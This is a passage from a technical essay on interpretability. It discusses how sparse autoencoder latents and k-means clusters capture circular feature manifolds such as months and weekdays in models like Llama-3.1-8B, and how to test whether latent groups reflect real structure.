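For a single manifold, shattering is much like k-means. Suppose the months are spread evenly around a circle and k-means divides it into 12 equal arcs. The centroids explain about 98% of the variance, and the distances between them show the order of the months. Adding one local direction to each region, as in the mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted, lets the region follow the curve and reduces the unexplained variance from 2.3% to about 0.01%.

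The difference appears when a second circle, for days of the week, is active at the same time:

| Description | Months alone | Months and days together |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, one for each combination | 12 | 84 |
| Shattered latents, one for each month or day | 12 | 19 |
| Captured circles, two directions each | 2 | 4 |

Even a shattered dictionary can reuse its latents for months whatever the day is.

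Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than it had dimensions. Among the latents that responded to years, some tracked the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others indicated the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Each label is accurate for part of the curve, but you couldn't tell from either one that the curve exists.

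This makes it hard to decide how to group the latents. Cosine similarity worked for Engels and colleagues, but it can fail because latents for distant parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three sets. Measures based on firing patterns did better. One of these estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, after accounting for the other latents. Bhalla and colleagues also applied this measure to a whole dictionary and found a previously unknown manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

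Nine latents are too few to settle the matter. One of the researchers who found the circles in GPT-2 reported the opposite, that cosine similarity gave interesting groups and grouping latents by how often they fired together did not. That researcher's measure of firing also differs from the one Bhalla and colleagues used. Latents that cover separate arcs of a circle rarely fire together, so a simple count would separate them, but the measure Bhalla and colleagues used can treat the rarity as a sign that they belong together.

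### What would show that a group is real

Even when closeness carries meaning, we can't infer that a cluster corresponds to a feature, because the proof about partitions holds however the directions are arranged. But a cluster can still reflect real structure in the activations. A cluster of "March" tokens might be an arc of the circle of months, and a cluster of winter passages might reflect features whose directions are close together because they co-occur.

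If a cluster is part of a curve, activations for inputs with intermediate meanings should lie between it and its neighbours. Engels and colleagues found this in Mistral, where activations for "very early" on a given day were nearer the previous day than those for "very late". Moving an activation towards the neighbouring cluster should also change the output gradually. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama from the centroid for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly. These centroids came from labelled tokens, but the same test would work on clusters found by k-means. If closeness instead reflects co-occurrence, features that occur together more often in the training data should have closer clusters.

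Any such test needs a comparison with meaningless groups. For example, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for groups of latents in Gemma-2-9B whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape, with each corner standing for one possibility and points inside standing for mixtures. Such a shape can also appear when each latent merely covers its own part of the space, so the paper tests whether position within the shape predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent does.

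Five of 13 promising groups passed at least one of two versions of the test, one using points near the corners and the other using points inside. None of three random groups passed either version. This control is weak, because even if random groups passed as often as the promising ones, all three would fail about 23% of the time.

The steering results were less clear. The random groups scored up to 0.36, about as well as most of the real ones. The highest score, 0.42, came from a group of six latents that seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. It was the only group that both passed the prediction test and had a positive steering score. But it passed the prediction test only near the corners, not inside the triangle, where a real mixture should have the clearest advantage over a single latent.
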